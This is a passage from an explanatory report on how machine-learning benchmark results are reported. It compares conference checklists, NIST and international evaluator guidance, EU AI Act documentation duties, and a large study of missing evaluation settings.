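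Scientists in other fields often use machine learning too, and they make different mistakes. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a 32-item checklist for them, in eight sections. Its 19 authors came from computer science, mathematics, social science and health research. One section covers leakage, in which information about the test data gets into training. In studies that predict premature birth, for instance, researchers often copied the rare cases to balance the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so copies of one patient's record could end up in both.

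| Subject | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | No separate question; the guidelines ask for code that reproduces the baselines too | No separate question | Justify that the baselines are appropriate |
| Compute | Hardware, memory and running time for each experiment; whether the whole project used more | Number of parameters, total budget (such as GPU-hours) and hardware | The computing environment, so that others can rerun the study |
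| Tuning | Hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | The search and the best values found | How the authors tuned and selected their models |
| Variation | Error bars or significance tests, and which sources of variation they cover | Summary statistics, and whether a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run | Uncertainty estimates and how the authors calculated them |
| Failures | Limitations of the work | Limitations of the work | Checks for leakage, and where the findings may not hold |
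| Penalty | Desk rejection if the checklist is missing | Possible desk rejection for misleading answers | None, unless a journal adopts it |

Weak baselines produced many of the false gains described earlier, but neither conference checklist includes a question about baseline strength, so reviewers have to notice the problem themselves. ACL (2023) told its reviewers to check that baselines were strong and well tuned, and that a good result was "not just the best of an unknown number of runs". It added that papers should "ideally" report the compute budget.

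None of the three covers failures in as much detail as the previous section recommends. An author can describe a method's limitations in general terms without examining any failed cases.

The conferences' compute questions also suit training better than testing. A researcher who compares two scaffolds around a closed model has no parameter count to report and may have used no GPUs. The useful figures would be tokens, attempts and price per task, but the conferences don't ask for them. An author could truthfully answer every compute question and still compare a system that made 23 attempts at each problem with one that made a single attempt.

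### Did the checklists change papers?

Only 10% of the EMNLP 2018 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled gave the number of tuning trials. After the language-processing conferences introduced the older reproducibility checklist, papers reported more about hyperparameters, validation scores, efficiency and summary statistics. Among 10,405 submissions with checklist responses, those with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Authors claimed to release their code for only 46% of the submissions.

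This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the checklist improved reporting, which might have improved anyway as more researchers came to care about reproducibility. The link with acceptance is also ambiguous, because careful teams may both write better papers and report more. Authors who notice the link have a reason to answer "yes" whenever they can find some way to defend it.

Publishing checklist answers makes it riskier for authors to give misleading ones. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that every accepted paper would include its completed checklist, at EMNLP and at later conferences in the ACL family. Misleading answers could already lead to a desk rejection, but only if someone noticed them during review. Now a reader who sees "yes, section 4" beside the question on error bars can check section 4.

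### Voluntary guidance from governments

In January 2026, NIST published a draft on benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). The draft sets out preliminary practices for voluntary use and was open for comment until 31 March. In early December, the list of updates from NIST's AI centre included no final version.

The draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. According to Princeton University's comment, it recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share the details of the evaluation, consider publishing item-level results alongside averages, and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing full transcripts as an "emerging" practice rather than a standard one. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to also consider readers without technical training, since evaluation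 results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance decisions.

The draft presents the number of attempts per item as a setting to weigh against cost, but the Princeton researchers objected that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. Their definition of reliability includes getting the same result each time and coping with a reworded request.

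Their proposal makes sense for claims that an agent is dependable, because one run can't support such a claim. It makes less sense as a rule for claims about average accuracy, where the money is usually better spent on testing more tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU, including the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 it finished *Best Practice*, a guide for independent evaluators, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented as the group's first. The guide covers automated tests of language models, but it leaves agents mostly to other documents and doesn't cover how to interpret results.

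On the subjects of earlier sections, its advice is more specific than any of the conference checklists:

- **Baselines.** Consider a human or AI baseline, and make sure that the baseline's own score is statistically sound.
- **Settings.** Report the reasoning effort beside the result. Record the temperature, the model version and the company that served the model, since the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers.
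- **Tuning.** Keep a record of every setting tried, including the ones discarded, and tune on different items from those used for the final score.
- **Variation.** Run several attempts per item, and report standard errors or intervals.
- **Failures.** Read transcripts, especially of failed runs, and sort the failures into categories.

The guide's main gap is in cost reporting. It discusses how evaluators can keep costs down, but it has no instruction to publish the price of a run beside the score.

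It also recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do. This is sensible, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. ARC Prize dealt with the same problem by publishing scores from two harnesses.

The Network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's items for tuning and the other 20–30% for the final test, so that tuning doesn't bias the final score. However, the smaller test set makes that score less precise. A benchmark of 500 items would have only 100 to 150 left for the test, and the standard error for a model with 70% accuracy would rise from 2.0 points to between 3.7 and 4.6. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that a very large benchmark doesn't need so many tuning items. For a small benchmark, it would often be better to tune on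 a different benchmark of the same kind and keep all the items for the final score.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a shorter post by network member ISED Canada, proposes that every evaluation report at least its purpose, method, model and settings, limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. Most of the technical guidance omits conflicts of interest, although several comparisons in earlier sections came from teams testing their own product.

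The post also gives an example in which one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 87. It says that because the two confidence intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. Checking for overlap is a crude test when both models are given the same questions, but the conclusion holds in this example. Even if the second model got right everything that the first did, plus four more questions, the result could easily be chance. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

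All of this is voluntary. Even the word "shall" in a separate NIST draft on AI documentation applies only to those who choose to adopt the document and then claim to conform to it. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the agency's AI centre, which now has that name, works through voluntary standards and agreements.

### What the EU requires

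The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, as defined in the Act.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 240 times as many as for the 7-billion-parameter model in the section on compute. For these models, the documentation must also describe how the company evaluated the model and what it found, including the criteria, metrics and method of identifying limitations. The Act doesn't set a number of runs or require error bars or the price of each task.

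Companies give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. A regulator can therefore find out how much compute went into a model when readers of the launch announcement can't.

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, the code's safety chapter says more about the quality of evidence than the Act does. As the Network's guide notes, an appendix requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must measure what it appears to measure, the result must hold outside the test, and someone else must be able to get the same result.

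These are also good standards for benchmark claims, but the code applies them to evaluations of serious risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Signing the code does not commit a company to follow them when it advertises a higher score on a programming benchmark.

### What public results leave out

The largest check of actual practice is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), which combined public records of test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and counted what was missing. The abstract gives the total as 101,843 results, while the main text gives 101,955.

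Part of the work was to establish what each score referred to. For example, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" turned out to be from a test by the company Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, a smaller set of problems. Comparing it with another model's score on the full MATH benchmark would mean comparing results from two different tests.

The team deliberately made its reproducibility test easy to pass and did not require seeds or hardware details. For an ordinary benchmark, a record needed only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model could write. For an agent benchmark, it also needed the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

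| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one of these basic settings | 96.5% |
| Results missing the maximum number of tokens | 95.6% |
| Results missing the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent results missing the evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
| Basic settings present when the developer reported the result | 0.0% |
| Basic settings present when a third party reported it | 16.6% |
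| Documentation present for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Combinations of model and benchmark reported by only one party | 98.2% |

The comparison between developers and third parties covers the same 180 combinations of model and benchmark, so a difference in what they tested can't explain the gap.

However, a missing field in the database doesn't always mean that nobody published the information. The records come from testing software, scraped leaderboards and volunteers. Testing software logs the temperature automatically, so an independent evaluator who uses it may get credit without extra effort. A company might give the same setting in a PDF footnote, and it would count as missing if nobody copied it into the database. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, also don't let users set a temperature. The 0.0% is good evidence that developers' settings are missing from the places where people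 compare models, but weaker evidence that developers never disclose them.

The figure for benchmark documentation needs even more caution. The team looked for 28 items of information about each benchmark, so the median of 10.7% means three items, one of which was always the score itself. Many of the 28 items come from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark was therefore one of those without a description, and would have scored badly however well its creators had documented it.

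When several organisations did report the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (52%). Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark, regardless of the number of items. On a test with 30 questions, like AIME, two more correct answers raise the score by more than 5 points. Differences in settings could easily account for much of the rest, but without the settings, readers can't tell whether a given difference came from them or from chance.

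Results that only the developer had reported were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agent scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the budget and the machine. ARC Prize published the effort level, harness and cost side by side for GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests. It acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. The same is true of "better at coding". The advice is useful, but publishing it does not commit the company to reporting every score that way.

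### The argument over checklists

The most common complaint about checklists is that people fill them in without changing what they do. This is easy to do because conferences can check that a form is complete much faster than they can check that the answers are true. Reuel and colleagues add that forms repeat work already done for other documents, leave the information scattered, and have never been widely adopted. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. However, reporting rose after the language-processing conferences adopted their checklist, which suggests that at least some authors took it seriously.

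Critics also object that reporting is a burden, especially for small groups, but this is a poor excuse for much of what is missing. Temperature and maximum length are settings in the program that runs the test, so reporting them takes one line of text and no computing. Each was missing from more than nine in ten results. In the 180 matched cases, the results with no settings at all came from large AI companies, which have far more staff than most independent evaluators.

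Copying the same line into five different forms takes time, though, and this adds up over hundreds of benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues propose collecting the information automatically from testing software and existing records, then showing readers what is missing without grading anyone. They built the system that does this, so they have an interest in the idea, but results from third parties support it, since more settings are published where software records them. Industry also seems to value a common format. NIST reports that companies in particular expect standard documentation to reduce the time and expertise required.

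A stronger objection is that strict standards favour those with the most compute. Error bars over repeated runs, a properly tuned baseline and a curve of score against cost all require compute that a university group may not have. Running two expensive agents nine times each could cost $360,000, as calculated earlier. If reviewers required these results for publication, only rich laboratories could make claims about the best systems.

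Few of the rules go that far. NeurIPS accepts "too expensive" as a reason for missing error bars. ISED Canada wants the amount of disclosure to depend on the system's risk and potential impact. According to the Network's guide, nobody has settled which items an evaluator with little money should do first. The results in earlier sections suggest that such an evaluator could start by publishing the settings and item-level results, which need no new runs, then add a simple baseline, and only then pay for repeated runs.

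Reporting compute can help a small group. If a university's method scores half a point below a company's, most readers will conclude that the university's method is worse. They may change their minds if they learn that the company tried 500 configurations and the university tried 10.

Supporters of disclosure say that anyone who can't produce the evidence can make a smaller claim, such as "scored higher in one run on these 500 tasks". This answers the objection about compute in principle, but a modest claim is less likely to impress a reviewer. Nearly all the abstracts that McGreivy and Hakim sampled mentioned only good results, which suggests that the pressure to impress is strong. Authors are unlikely to make smaller claims unless reviewers stop punishing them for it. In its 2023 instructions, ACL went some way towards this by telling reviewers to ask what the field had learned from a paper,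 and by treating a high score as only one possible strength.
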